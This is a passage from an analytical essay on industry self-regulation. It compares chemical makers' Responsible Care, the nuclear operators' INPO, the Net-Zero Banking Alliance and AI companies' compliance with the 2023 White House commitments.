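Most of this shows that the accusers still follow the norm. The United States had drawn the distinction before 2015, and American agencies risked little by repeating it. China's conduct is a better test, and its record is mixed. It accepted a distinction it had previously called hypocritical, and its hackers became less active or less visible for a time. When the accusations resumed, China denied them. The denials suggest that China still saw a disadvantage in openly rejecting the rule, but they do not show that this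 disadvantage was great enough to stop the thefts.

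## Chemical makers and nuclear plant operators: two attempts at industry self-regulation

The United States and China never gave anyone the authority to decide whether China had broken its pledge on cyber-theft. Companies that make a joint promise can appoint their own inspectors, and two American industries faced that choice after disasters. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and had it inspect their plants. Chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but for more than a decade they let each company assess itself.

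### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Bhopal damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Even a careful company could therefore suffer for another's accident, and it could do little about this alone.

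The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning with neighbours, distribution and the care of products after sale.

These codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, which made it very hard to breach. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

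Each company reported its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Trade associations have reasons to be lenient with their members. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, because cartels can also use joint fines and boycotts. Associations also need members, and Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes, notes that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining.

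Supporters of Responsible Care hoped it would work without penalties. Executives of lagging companies might feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers might come to care more about pollution, and companies might learn cheaper ways to reduce it. The association held thousands of meetings partly for these purposes.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these hopes with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

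Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

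On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year for companies and 0.021 for individual plants (a standard deviation here is the typical spread among similar plants). In total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind its competitors.

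King and Lenox found no sign that membership in Responsible Care helped, but these figures are not enough to conclude that it made companies worse. Members may have differed from other companies in ways that the data did not capture. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, this method estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period.

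Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at the average plant in the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the difference equals three to four years of that decline.

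To separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of company joins, they relied on the fact that companies join as a whole while pollution varies from plant to plant. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join, and its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change in Louisiana probably comes from membership. This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers use what they learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

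The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and method. The earlier version covered fewer plants and mostly found no difference in pollution relative to plant size, but a few of its calculations showed members doing 7 to 9 percent worse. Neither version found that members did better on average. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that scholars still disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general, and that some consider them quite effective.

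Responsible Care seems to have done more for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions because outsiders can see accidents more easily. An explosion makes the news and harms every company's reputation, while a few extra tons of emissions may go unnoticed.

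### Adverse selection

In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) explains why unenforced promises attract companies that do not intend to keep them, a problem known as adverse selection. Outsiders can see which companies belong to a programme but not how well each one behaves, so they give every member some of the same credit. A member sued after a leak, for example, can argue that it followed the industry's accepted practices, and this protection is most useful to the companies that expect the most trouble.

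Suppose that lawsuits, protests and inspections cost a dirty company $10 million a year and a clean one $4 million. Membership costs $3 million in fees and paperwork but halves these other costs. The dirty company saves $5 million by joining and comes out $2 million ahead. The clean company would save only $2 million and be $1 million worse off, so it stays out.

As dirty companies join, outsiders may trust the programme less. The dirty company gains from joining if membership removes more than 30 percent of its other costs, but the clean company gains only if it removes more than 75 percent. So as trust falls, clean companies stop joining long before dirty ones leave.

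Now suppose that the programme inspects its members and expels those that do not meet its code. The clean company already meets the code, but the dirty one would have to spend another $8 million a year to do so. If outsiders come to trust the programme enough that members face no other costs, the clean company gains $1 million by joining and the dirty one loses $1 million. The threat of expulsion reverses which company wants to join, and it may do so even if the programme never expels anyone.

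King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies outside it. However, the trade association that ran the programme was more than a century old and enrolled its existing members automatically, so most of the companies in the programme in 1990 had not joined the association because of it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than those that stayed out, but so did those that left. The evidence that members polluted more is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme attracted heavier polluters.

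Some large companies had good reasons to stay even if other members did nothing to improve the industry's reputation. Lenox mentions Dow and DuPont, which made so many chemicals that they gained a great deal from any improvement.

In a 2003 study, Lenox and Nash compared four programmes across more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful ones did not. This fits the theory, but with only four programmes, other differences between them could explain the result, and Lenox presents expulsion only as a likely explanation.

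Responsible Care eventually brought in outside checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one of its representatives answered Lenox's criticism by saying that the association had replaced the old codes and now required independent verification of plant security. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. But stricter rules do not prove that conduct improved, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing its pollution without confirming that the pollution is falling.

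### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

INPO sends teams to observe work at a plant, from the control room to the maintenance workshops. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know good practice and are hard to fool. The teams compare their findings with those of earlier visits and present them to the company's chief executive in person. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating. Plants with poor ratings receive extra visits and may have their next full inspection early.

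INPO shares the ratings within the industry but not with the public. At an annual meeting, its president would show the chief executives how each company had scored, so the head of a badly run company had to face peers who knew how poorly it had done.

INPO's reports also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required Philadelphia Electric to share them as a condition of cover. The utilities own this insurer jointly, so the owners of safe plants have a financial interest in how others run theirs. Federal law strengthens this interest by requiring all reactor operators to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own liability insurance.

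INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, describing the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored INPO's findings for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

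In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned a year later and gave the plant a 5, the worst rating. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive when they met the inspectors that INPO sent a special letter about it. Pate visited the chief executive again in April 1986, after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. That June the NRC criticised the plant for much the same failings. In October INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

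Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them, and Pate thought this probably made the operators' behaviour worse. The engineers reported the operators to the company's management and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down. In the company's own interviews, witnesses said that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep.

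Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's attitude. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its interviews and gave way only after Pate insisted.

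Pate then bypassed the managers and wrote to the board. He blamed senior management, called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988 and the chief executive retired in April, which the campaign group TMIA attributes to INPO's criticism. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

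INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its ratings, visits and private warnings did not fix it. Pate's letter seems to have had more effect, though by then the company was losing millions of dollars a month and needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO's inspectors also had not realized how badly the operators behaved. Pate admitted that the situation was worse than the company had told INPO, and operators were presumably more careful when inspectors were watching.

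The Peach Bottom case also complicates the idea that INPO works by reporting bad operators to the regulator. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the decisive report came from contractors.

### Why nuclear operators had more reason to police each other

King and Lenox report that Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This is hard to test because practically all American nuclear operators joined, leaving no similar non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Still, INPO's success is plausible because it had several advantages over Responsible Care.

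Nuclear operators shared the cost of one another's accidents through their insurance, and they shared the damage to their reputation. Chemical makers mostly shared only a reputation, which a trade association can try to repair with publicity instead of cleaner plants. Nuclear power was also easier to inspect because a small number of companies ran broadly similar plants, while the chemical industry makes thousands of different products. The NRC could close a failing nuclear operator's plant, which could deprive the operator of its income. Responsible Care's trade association had never expelled a member, and expulsion was the worst penalty a failing member faced.

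Finally, the utilities hardly competed. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by state regulators, so they had little to lose by sending engineers to help another company or letting that company's engineers in. The two industries differed in all these conditions, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the body's evaluations might go to insurers and government regulators. According to Claims Journal (2010), the commission's co-chairman wanted the body to operate alongside strong federal regulation, not replace it.

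AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' advantages. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a serious accident at one of them could bring stricter rules for all. But they have no common insurer and no duty to pay for each other's accidents, so a careful developer has less reason to spend money and lose goodwill policing a careless one. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so a developer could receive a very poor inspection report and carry on as before.

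Inspection is possible in principle, since outsiders can test a model before its release. However, inspectors would need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets to learn how it trains and guards its models. INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities, but few AI developers would want a rival's engineers in their offices. Independent inspectors, such as the external auditors that six companies promised to appoint in September 2026, would avoid this problem.

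Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric had to buy replacement power, but its customers could not switch to another utility. If an AI developer holds back a model because of a bad inspection, its customers can move to a competitor the same day.

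## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: a shared commitment that competitors left

A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company may simply send the business to a competitor. If many banks make the same promise, each has less reason to fear this. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group that the United Nations Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI) convened and the banks led. It grew to more than 140 members, but many of the largest left from December 2024 onwards. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to shut it down, more than four years before their first emissions targets were due.

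### What the banks promised

In the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), members promised to align their financed emissions with limiting global warming to 1.5°C and reaching net zero by 2050, when the world would remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits. Financed emissions are the share of borrowers' emissions that accounting rules attribute to a bank's loans and investments. The promise covered them because banks emit little themselves but lend to companies that emit a great deal.

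Each member had 18 months from joining to set targets for 2030 and 2050, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. Within 36 months it had to set targets for all or most of nine high-emitting sectors, including coal, cement, and oil and gas. It also had to report its financed emissions and its progress every year. Each bank chose its own targets, which had to meet the alliance's criteria.

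The founders included Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and HSBC, according to Business Recorder. By March 2024 the alliance had 143 members with $74 trillion in assets, BusinessLIVE reported in *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024).

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) set out what happened to a member that fell short. UNEP FI staff reviewed each bank's public reports after 18 months and then annually. A bank that missed a deadline could request an extension, during which the alliance's website listed it as "awaiting targets". If it still failed, a steering group of 12 banks and a UN representative could declare it inactive for up to six months and then remove it from the list of members. A bank could also leave with a week's notice, and its name would come off the same list. Expulsion, the worst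 penalty, therefore differed little from leaving, except that UNEP FI would readmit an expelled bank only once it fully met the criteria.

These deadlines were easier to check than Responsible Care's vague codes, but they mostly required members to set targets and report on them. Within a year of the launch, the campaign groups ShareAction and Urgewald criticised members for continuing to finance fossil fuels. UNEP FI replied that claims of a breach were premature because many members had joined only months earlier. Under the wording of the promise, UNEP FI was right, because a bank could not miss its 2030 target until 2030. The alliance closed before that date.

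### Did members lend differently?

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) is the most thorough study of the alliance's effect. It uses European Central Bank records of nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area from 2018 to 2023. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the alliance.

An oil company may borrow less because it needs less money, so a drop in members' lending to polluters would not by itself show that the alliance had an effect. Sastry and colleagues therefore measured the gap between changes in a bank's lending to the sectors it had targeted and changes in its other lending, then compared that gap between members and non-members. For example, if a member's lending to targeted sectors fell by 5 percent after it joined while its other lending rose by 1 percent, the gap would be 6 points. If banks outside the alliance showed the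 same gap, the alliance's estimated effect would be zero. In the strictest version, they compared loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year.

They found no sign that members withdrew from the sectors they had targeted, and could rule out with 95 percent confidence any cut larger than 2.7 percent. In worldwide lending to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, they could rule out a cut of more than 4 percent. Members were 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to begin lending to new borrowers in the sectors they had targeted, and their financing of renewable power projects did not grow significantly faster.

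A bank can also keep lending to a polluter and press it to become cleaner. But companies that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely to set their own climate targets. Among 844 companies in the European Union's carbon market, those that borrowed from member banks did not cut their emissions significantly more than those that borrowed from other banks.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that members had reduced credit to the sectors they targeted, but no more than other banks had. An observer who looked only at members would have concluded that the promise worked.

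Joining nevertheless improved members' reputations, raising their environmental, social and governance ratings by more than half a grade on average. Before the alliance existed, future members lent 1.39 percent of their money to mining, against 0.47 percent for other banks. This resembles the adverse selection that Lenox describes in other voluntary programmes, but it could also reflect the banks' size. The average member had €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the average non-member, and large banks face more public pressure to join.

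Other studies disagree about whether banks withdraw from polluters. Sastry and colleagues cite Kacperczyk and Peydró, and Ye, who found that lenders moved away from companies that reported high emissions, and Green and Vallee, who found that lenders withdrew from coal mining. They also cite several studies that found no withdrawal. They think the results differ partly because researchers define polluters and committed banks differently. Their own study avoids this by using the banks' formal promises and the sectors the banks themselves chose.

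Their data end in 2023, only about two years after most members joined, and cover no American banks. Members might have cut their lending later, as 2030 approached. But banks planning to do so would probably not have taken on new borrowers in those sectors faster than their competitors.

### How the alliance came apart

American banks had considered leaving well before they did. Sastry and colleagues cite a September 2022 *Financial Times* report that some were threatening to leave because of legal risks. The alliance still tightened its rules in April 2024, when members voted to extend the promise from loans to activities such as helping companies issue shares and bonds.

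The legal risk came mainly from antitrust law. Republican politicians argued that banks in climate alliances might be colluding illegally against fossil fuel companies, since competitors may not agree to deny an industry credit. They also planned to exclude such banks from state business, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. The alliance could answer that each bank set its own targets, but stricter common rules would have weakened this defence. AI developers may face the same difficulty if they agree to slow down together.

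In November 2024 Donald Trump won the presidential election, and a group of Republican state attorneys general sued BlackRock and other asset managers, alleging that they had conspired against coal. The attorneys general cited the companies' membership of net-zero coalitions as evidence, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*. The case showed that membership could be used against a company in court, although it did not involve the banks' alliance.

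If Sastry and colleagues are right, the accusation was largely wrong about what the banks did, at least in Europe. Banks would still have had reason to worry, because American courts can find some agreements between competitors illegal regardless of their effects, and even a weak case is expensive to defend. In the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, climate consultant Frances Sawyer said that such cases had no solid legal basis but that the fear of a hearing had deterred companies anyway.

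| Date | Departures |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase, then several Canadian banks |
| March 2025 | Several Japanese banks, including MUFG |
| April 2025 | Triodos, a Dutch bank |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays, UBS |

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. The 2024 guidelines had said that banks "shall" set a 2050 target consistent with 1.5°C or explain why they had not. The new text said only that they "should" set one, and it referred to the Paris Agreement's looser goals of keeping warming well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C (Ballotpedia, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance drops its climate goal (2025)*). The 18-month deadline also became a recommendation (ABN AMRO, *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*). The alliance's chair told Furness (2025, *Net Zero Banking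 Alliance drops 1.5 target*) that the new rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy.

The alliance closed even though it had loosened its rules. On 27 August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing it with published guidance that any bank could use. Members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October, as AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported.

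### Did each departure cause the next?

The banks may have left because others did, or because they were all reacting to the same change in American politics. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose six banks each gain $11 million a year from membership, and a political campaign against the alliance costs the members $60 million a year, split equally. Each loses $10 million to the campaign, so all six stay. If one leaves, the other five lose $12 million each and would do better to leave too. If the cost of the campaign doubles instead, each of the six loses $20 million and leaves whatever the others do. In both cases, an outsider sees six banks leave in quick succession.

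Politics is the better explanation for the first departures. The six largest American banks had stayed through at least two years of legal threats, then all left within about five weeks, soon after the election and before Trump took office. Goldman Sachs's exit may have made leaving easier for the other five, but they left too quickly for the timing to show whether it did.

The Canadian banks, which followed within weeks, are a weaker test than they seem. They were outside the reach of American voters, but several do a lot of business in the United States and so had reason to worry about American politicians. In April 2025 the alliance still had 128 members, including many smaller banks with little American business. If departures alone had been enough to drive banks out, more of these members should have left by then.

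The European departures are better evidence that each exit made others more likely. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also have American businesses, but they waited more than six months after Trump's election to leave. If they had been reacting to the election alone, they would probably have left sooner. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. We would expect this in an assurance game once too few others keep the promise, although a bank might also blame its competitors to avoid admitting that it had given in to political pressure.

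The banks that left were larger than average, so between early 2024 and April 2025 membership fell by about a tenth while members' combined assets fell by more than a third, from $74 trillion to $47 trillion. A global bank that stayed would have kept a promise that most of its main competitors no longer shared. Similarly, the asset managers' own net-zero initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

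Triodos left for the opposite reason, announcing its departure on the day of the April vote. Portfolio Adviser's *NZBA members vote to drop 1.5°C alignment target requirement* quotes the bank's complaint that members were "lowering the climate ambition of the alliance". Looser rules may persuade reluctant members to stay, but they make membership less valuable to the most committed ones. In this case, the looser rules drove out Triodos and did not stop HSBC, Barclays and UBS from leaving.

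Most plausibly, therefore, American politics caused the first wave of departures, and the loss of those banks then made membership less attractive to other global banks. The order of departures cannot show how much each cause contributed, because American pressure continued throughout.

### Which banks kept their own targets

Banks that left the alliance could keep their climate targets, and most of the American banks did at first. In early 2025, Wells Fargo became the first of them to drop its 2030 and 2050 financed-emissions goals (ESG Today, *Wells Fargo Drops Net Zero Goal*), though it kept its goals for sustainable finance and its own operations. The other five still had their targets then, according to the Sierra Club, which considered those targets too weak. This suggests that those five left mainly to escape the risks of belonging to the alliance, since a bank that only wanted to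 drop its targets could have done so on its own.

HSBC put its 2030 targets under review months before it left the alliance. RBC and Scotiabank, two of Canada's largest banks, kept theirs for more than a year after Canadian banks left. In April 2026 both dropped their 2030 targets for financed emissions, and Scotiabank also dropped its 2050 goal, according to The Canadian Press' *RBC, Scotiabank pull back on climate goals* (2026). They blamed weaker government climate policies and rising energy demand, which Scotiabank attributed partly to AI. Staying in the alliance might not have prevented this, because its April 2025 rules only recommended targets.

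The retreat now extends well beyond these banks. *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that their climate ambition had fallen overall in three years. Target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, before any of the large American banks left. Members having met the alliance's deadlines would explain some decline, but not why some banks cancelled existing targets.

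However, Husing, Moraes and Macfarland of S&P Global report that the share of financial institutions with net-zero targets for their loans or investments rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025. Their survey is broader, covering asset managers and other companies as well as banks, so both findings can be true if smaller institutions adopted targets while some of the largest banks dropped theirs.

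Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* reports that European banks scored highest in the TPI Centre's assessment, partly because European Union rules require them to disclose their financed emissions. These rules still apply to a bank that leaves an alliance. Disclosure lets outsiders check whether the bank is keeping any targets it still has, though it does not force the bank to lend less to polluters.

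## The 2023 White House commitments: how compliance was measured

To find out whether AI companies were keeping the promises they made to the Biden White House from July 2023, outsiders had to search the companies' blog posts, technical reports and terms of service. They had no equivalent of the European Union rules that let outsiders see how a bank's financed emissions change, whether or not the bank belongs to an alliance. Wang and colleagues used these sources to score all 16 companies that signed. Their scores are the most detailed public evidence on compliance, but they measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what the companies did.

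### The eight promises

The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
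5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI

The companies signed in three rounds, in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024. All accepted essentially the same commitments, although their businesses differ greatly. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

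The July 2023 wording applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so it covered none of the models people were using when the companies signed. A company that never caught up with GPT-4 could have kept releasing untested models without breaking its commitment. The September wording avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

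### From a promise to a score

In the seventh promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Whether a company has kept such a broad promise is hard to judge, so Wang and colleagues split it into four yes-or-no questions, one for each part. They split the other promises in the same way, for a total of 30 questions. The number per promise ranged from two, for rewards for reporting flaws, to seven, for public reports. They then wrote a more specific test for each question.

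The researchers accepted only evidence that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They started with each company's main documents, then searched for more with an AI tool and checked what it found. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the answers depended heavily on judgement.

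One question was whether a company's red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the first promise. These include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of connecting a model to other tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. Google's technical report on its Gemini models described red-teaming for many of these, but Wang and colleagues found nothing in it on connections to other tools. Google therefore scored zero on this question, the same as a company that had done no red-teaming. It earned the other two points for red-teaming because it had described red-teaming by both its own staff and outside groups. Overall, Google earned 23 of the 30 points, or 77 percent.

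Every question counts equally, so the promise on public reports affects the total score three and a half times as much as the promise on rewards for reporting flaws. If each promise counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53 to 49 percent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

### Which companies scored highest

The 16 companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53 percent. (The abstracts of different versions of the paper give 52 or 54 percent.)

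| Signed | Scores (percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The text of an earlier version gave Microsoft 83 percent, and even the published text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 percent, which is lower than their detailed scores.

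The gap in scores between the first two groups of companies is too large to dismiss in this way. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group scored higher because it had more time, since both groups had at least 15 months, while Apple had only five. They suggest that the promises suited the first group's businesses better.

Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six took the top six places. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, did no better than Adobe. This suggests the kind of company mattered more than the date of signing, though one exception is weak evidence. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence on two of the questions about sharing information.

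Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but half of them earned full marks only because their main models did not produce audio or images. Across all the commitments, 36 of the 256 points awarded were for promises that did not apply to the company, including half of Palantir's points. Without those points and the questions behind them, the overall average would be about 50 percent.

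Companies averaged 64 percent on public reporting. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published tests for severe dangers, such as models helping people make weapons. The averages were lower for red-teaming, at 35 percent, and for rewarding people who report flaws, at 34 percent. We would expect this pattern if companies mostly did what already suited them, which is what Downs and colleagues worried about in treaties with high compliance.

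### What the score counts

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything about their own conduct, so a company could keep the other promises in private and score zero on them. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it did not say which risks they covered. IBM sells services that detect threats from a client's own employees, but it scored zero on the question about insider threats because it had not clearly said that it used those services to protect its own models.

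For seven of the eight promises, therefore, a score of zero does not establish a breach. Public reports are the exception, since a company that promised a report and did not publish one has broken its promise. Only Anthropic earned all seven points for them. Companies that lost points still have two possible defences. They promised to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as this was responsible, and some of their models may have been too weak for the promises to cover. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that was arguably less powerful overall than GPT-4. If so, the July 2023 wording did not apply to it.

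Awarded points can also be misleading. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) reports that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and that a whistleblower told the *Washington Post* the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three points for red-teaming. They based two on its report on a later model, o1, and the third on its network of outside experts who help assess risks. OpenAI may have deserved all three, but a yes-or-no question about red-teaming does not distinguish a rushed week of tests from months of careful ones.

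The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He said OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewards because they judged that its programme included such problems. Their evidence dates from 2023, before Stein-Perlman's criticism, so a later improvement probably does not explain the disagreement.

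Half of the signatories published accounts of how they had met the promises, which suggests they saw some need to answer for them. Some companies judged their own compliance generously. Meta, for example, counted publishing material about its models as sharing information about risks, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for information that was not already public. Anthropic did more to help outsiders check its conduct by publishing a web page that matched each promise to what it had done.

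### When secrecy has a purpose

Of the eight promises, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. These figures count Palantir as a zero. In their detailed scores, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks because it did not seem to develop advanced models of its own. Using that score raises the average to 23 percent.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's permission. A developer has good reason not to explain exactly how it guards the weights, because the explanation would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of their three tests, so others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure. Anthropic had said it ran a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI had described a system that controls which employees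 can access the weights.

A company's description of its defences is good evidence of whether it has any, but not of whether it kept its promise to protect the model weights, because a company can truthfully describe a defence that a skilled thief would get past. An independent inspector who kept the details confidential could test the defences, much as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations rates nuclear plants without publishing the ratings.

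Some of the zeros have little to do with secrecy. Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of the models Wang and colleagues used to score them, so there was no need to protect those weights from theft after release, though both companies still had to guard them beforehand. But it seems inconsistent to give full scores for marking images to companies that don't generate any, while making no similar allowance for companies that release their weights.

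The tests were also hard to apply evenly. To earn the point for limiting access, a company had to show that it restricted access to the model weights specifically. Cohere had said that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed them, and it scored zero because this did not mention weights. Google earned the point for what looks like an equally general statement about access to its systems.

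### Did signing change anything?

Companies earned some of their points for things they did before making the commitments. Meta got two points for a climate research partnership and a university course that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce got one for work against child abuse that dates from 2019. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public event in August 2023, a month before they signed.

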